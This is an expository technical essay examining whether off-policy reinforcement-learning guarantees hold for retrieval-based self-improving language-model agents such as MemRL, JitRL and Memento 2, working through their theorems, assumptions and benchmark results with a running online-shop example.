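# Do off-policy reinforcement learning guarantees carry over to retrieval-based self-improvement?

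## What are off-policy guarantees, and how does a retrieval agent learn?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent uses rewards to learn how to act. In off-policy reinforcement learning, the agent learns about one way of acting from data produced by another. Theorists have proved many results about when this works and how much data it takes.

In retrieval-based self-improvement, a newer practice, an engineer leaves a large language model's weights unchanged and attaches a store of the agent's past attempts with their scores. For each new task, the agent looks up attempts that seem relevant and places them in the model's context. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists several related methods. In Reflexion, an agent comments on its failures in words and tries again. ExpeL extracts reusable lessons from a training phase, and Agent Workflow Memory derives routines from successful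 attempts. The main attraction is avoiding retraining, which is expensive and can damage the model's existing abilities.

Off-policy learning and retrieval agents both use old data to try to improve behaviour, so the theorems about off-policy learning might also apply to retrieval agents. This section defines the terms needed to check whether they do.

### States, actions and values

Suppose an agent uses a web browser to find the total of a customer's latest order in the back office of an online shop. The *state* is the information the agent has at a given moment, here the instruction and the open page. An *action* is something it can do on that page, such as typing the customer's name into the search box or opening the Orders menu. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, here 1 when the agent submits the right answer and 0 otherwise. An episode is one attempt at one task, and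 the *return* is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. Many treatments multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. This example doesn't use discounting.

A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose the agent's policy uses the search box 25% of the time and the Orders menu 75% of the time. The agent succeeds in 80% of attempts after using the search box and 40% after using the menu. These expected returns are the action values, $Q = 0.8$ and $Q = 0.4$. The state value $V$ is their average weighted by the policy's probabilities, so $V = 0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. The *advantage*, $A = Q - V$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. It is +0.3 for the search box and −0.1 for the menu, so the agent would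 do better if it used the search box more often.

The figure of 0.8 depends on both the search box and what the agent does once the results appear. If the agent later learns to sort the results by date, the same first action might be worth 0.95. Most problems with old data arise because a score from before that kind of change is evidence about the search box under the agent's old behavior.

### Learning from another policy's data

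In on-policy learning, the agent improves the same policy it uses to gather data. Off-policy learning involves two policies. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the one under study the *target policy* and the one that generates the data the *behaviour policy*. The textbook describes on-policy methods as simpler and usually more reliable, but off-policy methods can use data from almost any source, including human demonstrators and conventional controllers.

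In offline learning, the agent cannot collect any more data. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as an extreme case of off-policy learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two settings by whether the dataset grows. In the classic off-policy setting, the agent keeps adding experience to a buffer, and data from all the policies so far, $\pi_0, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_k$, are used to train $\pi_{k+1}$. In the offline setting, the agent trains on a fixed dataset that was collected once, perhaps with an unknown policy. The learner faces what-if questions in both settings, because a policy has to act differently from the behavior in the data to improve on it, and the data may contain little information about how that would turn out.

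A *guarantee* is a theorem that bounds an error, or a loss of performance, under listed assumptions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the usual form for a learned policy, which is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, its value lies within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible after $N$ episodes. Other theorems bound the error in estimating a given policy's value. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) separates these two goals because learning a policy concerns how well the agent acts, while estimating a policy's value concerns only how accurately someone can predict its results.

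The easiest case is estimating how often a fixed agent succeeds, which needs no off-policy theory. We can run the agent on $n$ independent tasks and count its successes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed success rate is within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 tasks and $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is about 4.3 percentage points.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, derive the off-policy counterpart. The $n$ episodes now come from a behaviour policy $\pi_D$, and the aim is to estimate the expected return $J(\pi)$ of a different target policy $\pi$. The estimator weights each episode's return by how much more, or less, likely $\pi$ was to take the same actions. If no episode is longer than $H$ steps, and the ratio $\pi(a|s)/\pi_D(a|s)$ never exceeds $C$, then with probability at least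 $1-\delta$

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C^{H}}{n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return and the sign $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The new term is $C^H$. With $C = 2$ and ten steps it equals 1,024, so the same precision takes about a thousand times as many episodes as it would with $C = 1$.

The theorem assumes that the episodes are independent and all come from one behaviour policy, whose action probabilities the analyst knows. That policy must give some chance to every action the target policy might take. The target policy must also be fixed, not chosen because it looked good on these same episodes. If any of these conditions fails, the estimate may still be good, but the theorem no longer supports it. Steier warns practitioners about this problem, citing bounds for linear models that people apply to arbitrary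 neural-network features and then trust too much.

### One cycle of a retrieval agent

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave retrieval agents a formal description that later systems have adopted. Its agent answers research questions using web search and other tools. One language model plans and another carries out the plan, and the weights of both stay fixed.

When a task arrives, a text encoder turns it into a vector, and the agent compares this vector with those of earlier tasks in its memory. It retrieves the $K$ closest *records*. Each record holds an earlier task, the agent's plan for it and a mark for success or failure. The memory keeps failures as warnings. The agent puts these records into the prompt with the new task, and the frozen model writes a plan. The second model executes the plan, and the planner revises it if the task is still unfinished. At the end, the answer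 receives a score of 1 or 0, and the agent adds a new record to its memory.

In the shop, a record of a successful search for another customer's order would make the model more likely to try the search box this time. Zhou and colleagues found that the memory added between 4.7 and 9.6 percentage points on tasks from a different distribution than the ones stored in it.

Their formal model starts from the *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and transition probabilities, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. Zhou and colleagues add a memory $M$, a finite collection of triples of state, action and reward. The agent's overall behaviour, or *composite policy*, is then

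$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{m \in M} \mu(m \mid s, M)\; p(a \mid s, m).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ a possible action and $m$ a record in the memory $M$. The *retrieval policy* $\mu(m|s,M)$ is the probability that the agent retrieves record $m$ in this state. The term $p(a|s,m)$ is the probability that the frozen model takes action $a$ when given the state and that record. The sum runs over all records the agent might retrieve.

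Suppose the shop agent's memory holds two records. It retrieves the first with probability 0.6, and the model then uses the search box with probability 0.9. It retrieves the second with probability 0.4, and the model then uses the search box with probability 0.5. The overall probability of using the search box is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$. Now the agent writes a third record, about a search that failed. The retrieval probabilities become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the model uses the search box with probability 0.2 when it sees the new record. The overall probability falls to $0.45 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.61$. The new record has changed the agent's behavior without changing the function $p$.

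The working system departs from the formula in three ways that matter for the theory. It retrieves several records at once, so $m$ stands for a set of records. The formula allows a random draw, but the system always takes the top $K$ records, so $\mu$ equals 1 for one set and 0 for all others. The formal model adds a record after every step, whereas the system adds records only after the task ends. This is convenient because each episode then comes from a single composite policy.

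### Three ways to use the memory

Retrieval agents differ in what they do with the scores, and a theorem that bears on one design can be irrelevant to another.

The simplest design, used in the basic version of Memento, retrieves episodes by similarity alone and puts them in the prompt with their scores. Nothing in the system computes a value. The model receives the scores as text, so any improvement has to come from how it responds to that text.

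Another design learns a value for each record and uses it to guide retrieval. A second version of Memento trains a small neural network to predict the probability of success on the current task with a given record in the prompt. The agent then retrieves the $K$ records with the highest predictions. Only the language model is frozen in this version; the small network keeps learning. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses no such network. It stores a running utility with each record and moves it towards every new score. In both systems, the "action" that has a value $Q(s,m)$ is the choice of a record, so neither system estimates the value of a step in the task itself, such as a click on the search box.

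In the remaining design, value estimates from memory change the model's action probabilities directly. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, store a state, an action and the return that followed. In a new state their agent retrieves similar entries and averages the returns for each action. Subtracting the average over all the retrieved entries gives an estimated advantage $\hat A$. The agent then adds $\beta \hat A$ to the model's logit for that action, the raw score from which the model computes a probability, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the correction. The resulting policy is

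$$\pi(a \mid s, M) \;\propto\; p(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(\beta \hat A(s,a)\big),$$

which replaces the sum over records above. In the shop, advantages of +0.3 and −0.1 with $\beta = 5$ would lift the search box from 25% to about 71%. This is a policy update of the kind found in reinforcement-learning textbooks, and the theorems have the most to hold on to here. With scored episodes in the prompt there is no explicit update rule to analyse, only a language model reading.

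### Every record changes the policy

In *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper written partly as dialogue, one character notes that the policy changes even though the model doesn't, because the memory changes. Let $M_t$ be the memory after $t$ tasks and $\pi_t$ the composite policy that uses it. The agent attempts task $t+1$ with $\pi_t$, and the record of that attempt changes $M_t$ to $M_{t+1}$ and therefore $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$. After many tasks, the memory holds one episode from each of many earlier policies, none of which is the current one. Strictly speaking, even the newest record is off-policy, because writing it changed the policy. The amount of change varies, though. A record that the agent never retrieves for shop tasks doesn't change its behaviour in the shop.

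A fixed memory is an easier case. The agents in *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) draw on a frozen bank of 623 successful attempts at web, office and app tasks. The composite policy therefore does not change during testing, and the bank is a fixed dataset, as in offline reinforcement learning. The data are still off-policy because they came from an agent without a memory.

The growing memory looks more like the buffer that Levine and colleagues describe, which holds experience from $\pi_0$ up to the latest policy. But an ordinary off-policy algorithm stores data and updates the policy in separate steps, so the designer can collect a thousand more episodes before any update or limit the update's size. In a retrieval agent, the two steps are not separate unless someone builds in a separation. *Memento 2* (Wang, 2025) maps memory writes to policy evaluation and memory reads to policy improvement, but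 the next retrieval can use a record as soon as it is written.

A retrieval agent's weights stay fixed, its records come from the earlier policies $\pi_0, \ldots, \pi_{t-1}$, and each new record updates the policy. Under these conditions, which theorems about learning from another policy's data still bound the performance of $\pi_t$, or the error in an estimate of its value?

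## What have the designers of retrieval agents proved?

The designers of three retrieval agents have published theorems about their own systems. In MemRL, the agent learns a utility for each record from scores. JitRL (Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning) uses stored returns to correct the model's action probabilities. Memento 2 presents a theory of the whole cycle of reading and writing, with no new experiments. The same formula appears in all three. It multiplies each option's reference probability by the exponential of its estimated value, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The options are actions in JitRL and records in the other two.

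### MemRL: a running utility for each record

Each record in Zhang and colleagues' MemRL holds a vector that represents the task, a summary of the attempt, and a utility $Q$. MemRL first collects up to five or ten records whose tasks are similar enough to the new one. It then rescales similarity and utility to a common spread within this pool, ranks the records by an equal mix of the two, and puts the top three or five into the prompt. If no record passes the similarity threshold, the model works without memory.

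After the attempt, MemRL updates every record that was in the prompt by the same rule,

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q),$$

where $r$ is the score and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.3. A record starts at $Q = 0$. One success with a score of 1 lifts it to 0.3, and a second lifts it to 0.51. The agent also writes a summary of the new attempt as a new record.

The main theorem concerns one task $s$ and one record $m$. It assumes that the model, the scoring and the mix of tasks never change, so that the expected score $\bar r$ for this pair is constant, and that the agent updates the pair infinitely often. After $t$ updates the expected error is

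$$\mathbb{E}[Q_t] - \bar r = (1-\alpha)^t\,(Q_0 - \bar r),$$

which goes to zero, and the variance of $Q_t$ approaches $\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\mathrm{Var}(r)$. The proof is short and correct. Each update removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the expected error and adds a little fresh noise.

So the utility converges only on average. If the agent succeeds half the time and scores are 0 or 1, the variance of the score is 0.25. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the limiting variance of the utility is 0.044, a standard deviation of about 0.21. That is about as precise as a plain average of six attempts, even if the agent uses the record a thousand times. Suppose one record leads to success 70% of the time and another 50%. By a normal approximation, the worse record will have the higher utility about a quarter of the time.

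A step size that shrinks with each use would make $Q$ a plain average, and the noise would fade to zero. A constant step size is useful because it can track a moving target. The theorem assumes a fixed target, and a constant step size is a poor choice in that case.

The condition about infinitely many updates is also hard to meet. Each attempt adds one record and updates at most five, so the average record receives at most five updates, however long the agent runs. After five updates, the expected utility is still 17% short of its target. In two of the benchmarks, the average record can receive at most three updates, which leaves its expected utility 34% short. A few frequently updated records may get close to their targets while most do not.

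Another gap between the theorem and the system is that the theorem gives each pair of task and record its own utility, whereas MemRL stores one number per record and updates it after every task that retrieves the record. If a record about sorting orders by date helps with order totals but hurts with refunds, its utility will depend on how often each kind of task retrieves it. Retrieval in turn depends on the utilities, so the value being estimated changes as the agent learns.

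Zhang and colleagues recognise this circularity and answer it with an argument from *generalised expectation-maximisation*, a family of algorithms that alternate between two steps. Neither step can lower a shared objective, so the objective can only climb. Their objective is

$$\mathcal{J}(\mu, Q) = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_m \mu(m|s)\,Q(s,m) \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\mu_{\text{sim}}(\cdot|s)\big)\Big].$$

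Here $\mu_{\text{sim}}$ is retrieval by similarity alone, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\mu$ departs from $\mu_{\text{sim}}$, and $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty for departing. One step holds the utilities fixed and chooses the best retrieval policy, which is proportional to $\mu_{\text{sim}}\exp(Q/\tau)$. The other holds retrieval fixed and moves the utilities towards the observed scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that retrieval and utilities both settle, and that this prevents catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the agent already had.

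This argument fails even for a fixed memory, because the two steps do not raise the same objective. $\mathcal{J}$ increases with $Q$. If a record with utility 0.9 takes part in an attempt that scores 0, the update sensibly lowers its utility to 0.63, which makes $\mathcal{J}$ fall. The update reduces a prediction error, which is a different function, and the monotonic-improvement theorem does not cover alternating between increasing one function and decreasing another.

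A growing memory would break the argument anyway. Each new record adds an option and changes $\mu_{\text{sim}}$, so the objective after 1,000 tasks is not the one the agent was optimizing after 999. Top-$k$ selection is also a problem, because the formula gives every candidate some probability and a small change in a utility changes retrieval only slightly, whereas MemRL takes the top $k$ with certainty, so a small change can swap a record in or out. A record that drops out receives no more updates, so an unlucky low estimate can stay low. Only the local results of the theory still hold. Utilities stay within the range of the scores, and if a pair's conditions really are constant, its utility hovers around the right value.

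The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. The agent made ten passes through five sets of tasks, covering programming, operating systems, databases, a text-based household and exam questions. On the tenth pass its mean success rate was 77.2%, compared with 73.6% for MemP, an earlier system that distils past attempts into reusable procedures, and 63.1% for the same models without memory. The base model varied between benchmarks, but every method used the same one within each benchmark. Success rates also rose with the utilities, from 21.5% in the lowest band to 88.1% in the highest.

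Some of this gain comes from recalling particular solutions, because the tasks repeat. Zhang and colleagues give this explanation for the exam questions, where success rose from 35.7% to 57.0%. When tested on new tasks with memory frozen, MemRL still outperformed MemP, 79.4% to 76.6%. However, MemRL still forgot how to solve some tasks. On the exam questions, tasks it had previously solved made up an average of 4.1% of its failures, compared with 5.1% for MemP.

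### JitRL: action values from neighbouring records

Li and colleagues work at the level of single steps. After each episode a language model, the evaluator, scores every step. On web tasks the scale runs from −3 for a clearly harmful action to +3 for a clearly useful one. These scores are the rewards behind each stored return $G$. In a new state $s$, the agent averages over the $k = 10$ most similar entries:

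$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{|N(s)|}\sum_{i \in N(s)} G_i, \qquad \hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{|N(s,a)|}\sum_{i \in N(s,a)} G_i, \qquad \hat A = \hat Q - \hat V.$$

$N(s)$ is the set of retrieved entries, and $N(s,a)$ contains those in which the agent took action $a$.

One of the three theorems concerns only the final step, in which the agent adds $\beta\hat A$ to the model's logits. The resulting policy maximises the expected $\hat A$ minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from the frozen model's policy. This result holds exactly even if the estimates $\hat A$ are wrong, so any claim about performance depends on how accurate they are.

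The consistency theorem addresses those estimates, and it deals openly with data from older policies. As the number of tasks $t$ grows, $\hat Q_t(s,a)$ converges in probability to $Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)$, the true value of the action under the *present* policy. The proof splits the error into three parts:

$$\big|\hat Q_t(s,a) - Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\big| \;\le\; L_Q\,\bar d \;+\; L_\pi\,\Delta_t \;+\; |\bar\epsilon|.$$

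The first part comes from using other states in place of $s$. Their average distance from $s$ is $\bar d$, and $L_Q$ limits how fast values change with distance. The second part comes from policy drift, measured by $\Delta_t$, the largest *total variation distance*, in any state, between the present policy and a policy that produced one of the retrieved records. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1. $L_\pi$ converts $\Delta_t$ into a difference in value. The last part is the average noise in the returns. Its standard deviation is at most $\sigma/\sqrt{k_a}$, where $\sigma$ bounds the noise in a single return and $k_a$ is the number of retrieved records with action $a$.

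Li and colleagues need six assumptions to send all three parts to zero.

| Assumption | What it requires | Can an engineer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth values | Similar states have similar values, under every policy | In part, by comparing returns from near-identical states |
| Zero-mean noise | A stored return equals the action's value under the policy of its time, plus an error that averages zero | In part, by comparing the evaluator's scores with real outcomes |
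| Neighbours and coverage | Memory and $k$ both grow without limit, $k$ becomes a vanishing share of memory, and the agent keeps visiting states near $s$ | Yes: $k$ is a setting, and a log can record the distances |
| Frequent actions | The number of retrieved examples of each action grows without limit | Yes, by counting |
| Vanishing policy drift | The policies behind the retrieved records approach the present policy in every state | Only on a sample of states |
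| Smooth dependence on policy | A small change of policy makes a small change in values | No need: it follows from bounded rewards and discounting |

The working system violates the assumptions about neighbours and frequent actions. With $k$ fixed at 10, $k_a$ can't exceed 10, so the noise term in the proof can't fall below about $0.32\sigma$ however large the memory becomes. If the ten entries cover three different actions, which is more likely, the figure is nearer $0.55\sigma$. Li and colleagues tested other values of $k$ on two text games and found that performance dropped below 8 and above 14, where more distant neighbours brought in irrelevant experience. Setting $k$ to 10 is reasonable for a memory of a few thousand entries, but it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

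Whether the smoothness assumption holds depends on how the agent describes a state. JitRL replaces identifiers in web addresses with placeholders, so the editing pages of two customers look the same. This helps the agent reuse experience. But if two states at distance zero have different values, no constant $L_Q$ is large enough to satisfy the assumption.

The theorem assumes that policy drift vanishes, which presupposes that learning has settled. The policy depends on the estimates, and the estimates converge only if the policy stops changing. The coverage assumption has a milder form of the same problem, because the policy determines which states the agent visits. The theorem therefore can't show that an agent will stabilise, though it can describe one that already has.

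The effect of the drift depends on $L_\pi$, and a bound in Wang's paper on Memento 2 gives a value for it. The proof applies to any two policies and shows that their state values differ by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest total variation distance between them, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. JitRL uses $\gamma = 0.1$ on web tasks, with step scores up to 3. If the action probabilities had shifted by 0.1 in every state, old records would be nearly harmless, because the value of an action would move by at most 0.074 on a scale from about −3.3 to 3.3.

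But such heavy discounting makes the return little more than the evaluator's score for the step itself, since the next step counts for a tenth and the one after for a hundredth. After reading the whole episode, the evaluator has to judge whether a click was useful in the long run. Its score for the click therefore reflects what the old policy did next, which the calculation above leaves out. If the evaluator were biased, convergence would not remove the bias, because the estimates would converge to the evaluator's assessment of an action.

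The remaining theorem combines the other two. It shows that the agent's policy approaches the one that the same logit correction would produce from the current policy's true advantages. Li and colleagues call this the optimal policy, but it is optimal only for the objective with the KL penalty. In the shop example with $\beta = 5$, an agent with perfect estimates uses the search box 71% of the time and succeeds in 68% of attempts, while always using the search box would give 80%. More data would not raise the agent's success rate, because the difference of 0.4 between the two actions, and therefore the correction, would stay the same.

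The implementation also divides the advantages by the largest absolute advantage among the candidate actions, a step the convergence proof does not cover. After this division, a lead of 0.01 can affect the update as much as a lead of 1. When all the actions are equally good, their estimated advantages differ only by noise, and the division scales that noise up to the size of a real difference.

The main tests used WebArena, a benchmark of working websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. The agent attempted each task five times in a row. On the fifth attempt, JitRL succeeded in 51.35% of tasks, compared with 36.30% for the same model without learning and 43.00% for an agent that kept transcripts of past episodes in its prompt. By then JitRL's memory held four attempts at the same task, so the result measures learning through repetition.

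Li and colleagues also report that JitRL beat WebRL, a method that trains the model's weights, by 60.00% to 46.06%, but JitRL used Gemini-2.5-flash and WebRL used Llama-3.1-70B. When both used Llama-3.1-70B and could not learn during the test, WebRL led by 46.06% to 40.88%. With 165 tasks, the Hoeffding margin on each rate is more than 10 points, so the ranking is uncertain. JitRL cost about $200 in this comparison and WebRL about $9,900. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and five attempts per task, during which both methods could learn, JitRL led by 32.97% to 27.27%. These results are better evidence that JitRL is a cheap way to learn from few attempts than that it generally outperforms training.

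### Memento 2: covering the space of tasks

Wang makes the memory part of the state. The agent's state is the pair $x = (s, M)$, its action is the choice of a record, and the frozen model belongs to the environment. The next state and memory then depend only on the present ones and the chosen record, so the standard theory of Markov decision processes applies. The retrieval policy is

$$\mu(m|x) \;\propto\; \mu_0(m|x)\,\exp\!\big(Q(x,m)/\tau\big),$$

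where $\mu_0$ favours similar records and always leaves some probability for retrieving nothing.

Wang proves that, for a fixed memory, the agent reaches the best retrieval policy under an objective that penalises departures from $\mu_0$. The agent alternates between computing the exact value of its retrieval policy and improving the policy by the formula above, and no round lowers the value. Both steps use the same regularised value, so this is a sound version of the argument attempted in MemRL. The proof requires exact values, which no working system has.

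A second result allows the memory to change, but much more slowly than the utilities. The step sizes for both must shrink over time, and the ratio of the memory step to the utility step must go to zero. In one version, the probability that the agent writes a record serves as the memory step. An agent that writes with probability $1/t$ after task $t$ would meet these conditions, but it would store only about ten of its first 10,000 attempts, whereas MemRL writes after every attempt. The result also requires the memory to stay bounded in size and its contents to settle.

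The best-known claim is that the agent approaches optimal behaviour as its memory covers the state space. The *coverage radius* $r_M$ is the largest distance from any possible state to the nearest stored one. Wang proves that

$$\sup_s \big|V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\pi_M}(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\varepsilon(r_M) + \delta_M\big),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\pi_M$ the composite policy with memory $M$. The term $\delta_M$ is the chance, in the worst state, that the agent retrieves something further away than the nearest record. The term $\varepsilon(r)$ describes the frozen model. Given *any* record from within distance $r$, the model's action probabilities must lie within $\varepsilon(r)$ of the optimal policy's, in total variation, and $\varepsilon(r)$ must go to zero as $r$ does. If $r_M$ and $\delta_M$ also go to zero, so does the loss of value.

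The theorem's result depends almost entirely on its assumption about the model. That assumption covers every nearby record, whatever action the agent took and whatever score it received. In the shop, a record of a failed search for the same order total would have to lead the model to the best action as reliably as a record of a successful one. An agent that stored tasks without actions or scores could satisfy the theorem equally well. The theorem therefore describes a model that can already choose the best action once it sees something similar, and the bound does not depend on learning from rewards.

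Coverage is also hard to achieve. If the states fill a space of $d$ dimensions, the radius $r_M$ shrinks at best like $n^{-1/d}$ with $n$ records, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many records, or 1,024 times for $d = 10$. The radius depends on the worst-covered state, so a single region that the agent never visits keeps it large. With infinitely many possible states, as in an open-ended stream of tasks, $r_M$ can reach zero only if the memory grows without limit. The result on slow writing assumes bounded memory, so the two results can't both apply in that setting.

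A similar tension arises in retrieval, because Wang's agent learns to prefer valuable records, while the coverage bound counts any choice other than the nearest record as an error. This tension is easy to fix, since the same proof works for any larger radius $r$, with $\varepsilon(r)$ in place of $\varepsilon(r_M)$ and $\delta$ as the chance of retrieving a record from outside $r$. The agent may then choose freely among the records within $r$, but the model must meet a stronger requirement.

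Even where the assumptions hold, the bound is often too loose to be useful. The values of any two policies differ by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound improves on this limit only when $\varepsilon + \delta$ is below $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the model's action probabilities would have to be within 0.05 of optimal even in its worst state.

*Memento-Skills*, which applies this theory to a library of reusable skills, presents its training results as "the bound tightening in real time". On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions in many subjects, training accuracy rose from 30.8% to 54.5% over repeated rounds, with smaller gains each time. The experimenters did not measure $\varepsilon$ or $\delta_M$, and almost any account of learning would predict diminishing returns when an agent retries the same questions with feedback. The results on unseen questions are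 better evidence that the system works, with accuracy of 38.7% compared with 17.9% for a version that could not revise its skills.

On GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, the full system scored 66.0% on the test questions and the restricted version scored 52.3%. Even so, the skill library covered the test questions poorly. The agent never used most of the skills it had refined in training, because no test question was similar enough.

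### Limits and finite bounds

JitRL's consistency theorem establishes convergence in the limit but gives no rate, so it doesn't bound the error for a memory of, say, 500 records. The three-part inequality in its proof holds for a memory of any size, and someone who could put numbers on $L_Q$, $\Delta_t$ and $\sigma$ could turn it into a finite bound. MemRL's formula for the expected error is exact after any number of updates, but only for a single pair whose conditions never change. Memento 2 has a bound for every finite memory, but it depends on the distance between the model and the optimal policy, which is usually unknown. An engineer could estimate that distance on tasks with known solutions, but would have to assume that the estimate holds for other tasks.

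No theorem in the three papers compares a retrieval agent's policy before a new record is added, $\pi_t$, with its policy afterwards, $\pi_{t+1}$, so none guarantees that the agent will be at least as good with the extra record. The closest result is Wang's for a fixed memory, which shows that better retrieval from the same records cannot lower the regularised value.

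## Does reading scored episodes improve the model's policy?

Reinforcement learning has a standard tool for comparing a policy before and after a change, the policy improvement theorem. Let $\pi$ be the present policy, $A^{\pi}$ its advantages and $\pi'$ a new policy. If

$$\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a) \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{in every state } s,$$

then $\pi'$ is at least as good as $\pi$ from every state. The new policy has to favour, on average, actions that did better than the old policy's average.

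Designers of ordinary algorithms choose a known formula that can be proved to meet this condition whenever the advantages are exact. Taking the action with the highest advantage, the argmax, meets it. Multiplying each action's probability by $\exp(\beta A)$ also meets it, because this moves probability from worse actions to better ones. A small enough step along the gradient of the expected return can also be proved to raise the return.

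How scored episodes in the prompt change the action probabilities depends on the frozen model, so the condition may hold for one model and fail for another.

Suppose the shop agent, which succeeds in 50% of attempts without memory, now retrieves records of those attempts at random. A model that copies the retrieved episode and ignores its score still succeeds 50% of the time. A model that copies only successful episodes uses the search box in 40% of attempts instead of 25%, and succeeds in 56%. A model that uses the scores to work out which action is better, and always takes that action, succeeds in 80%.

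Copying retrieved episodes works well when the episodes are good. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, retrieved episodes from a scripted expert in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment. The model's success rate rose from 29.9% to 83.6% without any training. The expert succeeded in 89.6% of tasks, so imitation is enough to explain the result, but a self-improving agent has no expert to imitate.

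### Models trained to learn from their context

*In-context reinforcement learning* is improvement that comes from experience in a model's context while its weights stay fixed. Most of the theory concerns transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) trained specifically to do this.

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks and saved each complete learning history, from the early failures to the later successes. They trained a transformer to predict the next action from the preceding history. Because the policy that generated the data keeps improving, the transformer can predict well only if it learns the improvement step, so that it predicts the actions of a slightly better policy than the one in its context.

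Their test on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, shows how much the training data matter. In training, the rewards nearly always favoured odd-numbered options, but the model still learned when the test rewards favoured even-numbered ones. A model with the same design, trained only on expert episodes, did poorly in both conditions. A general language model's training text probably contains much more finished work than scored trial and error, so we shouldn't assume that it has learned to improve from scored episodes.

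The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, is instead trained to predict the best action in a given state from a set of interactions with the same task. In a simple navigation task, the trained model clearly improved on the behaviour in its context rather than imitating it, earning an average return of 61.5 when the context was random behaviour that averaged 1.1.

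Lee and colleagues also prove that a closely related version of the model performs *posterior sampling*. This algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the tasks it might be facing, draws one, and acts optimally for it. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the expected total shortfall from optimal behaviour over $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$\mathcal{C}\,H^{3/2}\,S\sqrt{AK},$$

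up to logarithmic factors. The shortfall per episode therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is just the kind of guarantee one would like for a retrieval agent. The theorem assumes that the model fits its pretraining distribution exactly. The constant $\mathcal{C}$ bounds how much more likely any task is at test time than in pretraining, so the bound is empty for a task that pretraining never included. The context must also come from the current task, whereas a retrieval agent often uses records of other, similar tasks.

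Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, put both training methods into one framework and drop the assumption of a perfect fit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected total reward over $T$ rounds satisfies

$$\big|J_{\text{model}}(T) - J_{\text{expert}}(T)\big| \;\le\; c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right).$$

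Here the "expert" is the algorithm the model is trained to imitate, $c$ is a constant and $n$ is the number of pretraining histories. $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the model class, and $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ bounds how far the best model in that class falls short of the expert. $\mathcal{R}$ is an expected product of probability ratios between the expert and the algorithm that collected the data. It can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, like the $C^H$ in the bound for importance weighting.

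In Algorithm Distillation the two algorithms are the same, so $\mathcal{R} = 1$. But the model is then only as good as its source, and Lin and colleagues point out that more data can't make up for a poor source. They also prove that transformers can approximate several near-optimal algorithms for bandits and small Markov decision processes.

The most important symbol for a retrieval agent is $n$, which counts pretraining histories, so adding records to the memory doesn't tighten the bound. If the model never learned to imitate a good learning algorithm, the theorem gives no reason to expect a larger memory to help.

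More recent work analyses what the network itself computes. In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) study transformers pretrained to estimate the value of a policy. They prove that one of the optimal solutions to this training problem performs temporal-difference learning in context, which moves each value estimate towards the next reward plus the estimated value of the next state. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) show that a simplified transformer can repeat such updates by writing out intermediate results. The error shrinks geometrically with the number of updates, down to a floor that depends on the amount of data in the context. Both results are about estimating the value of a fixed policy, which doesn't by itself improve the policy.

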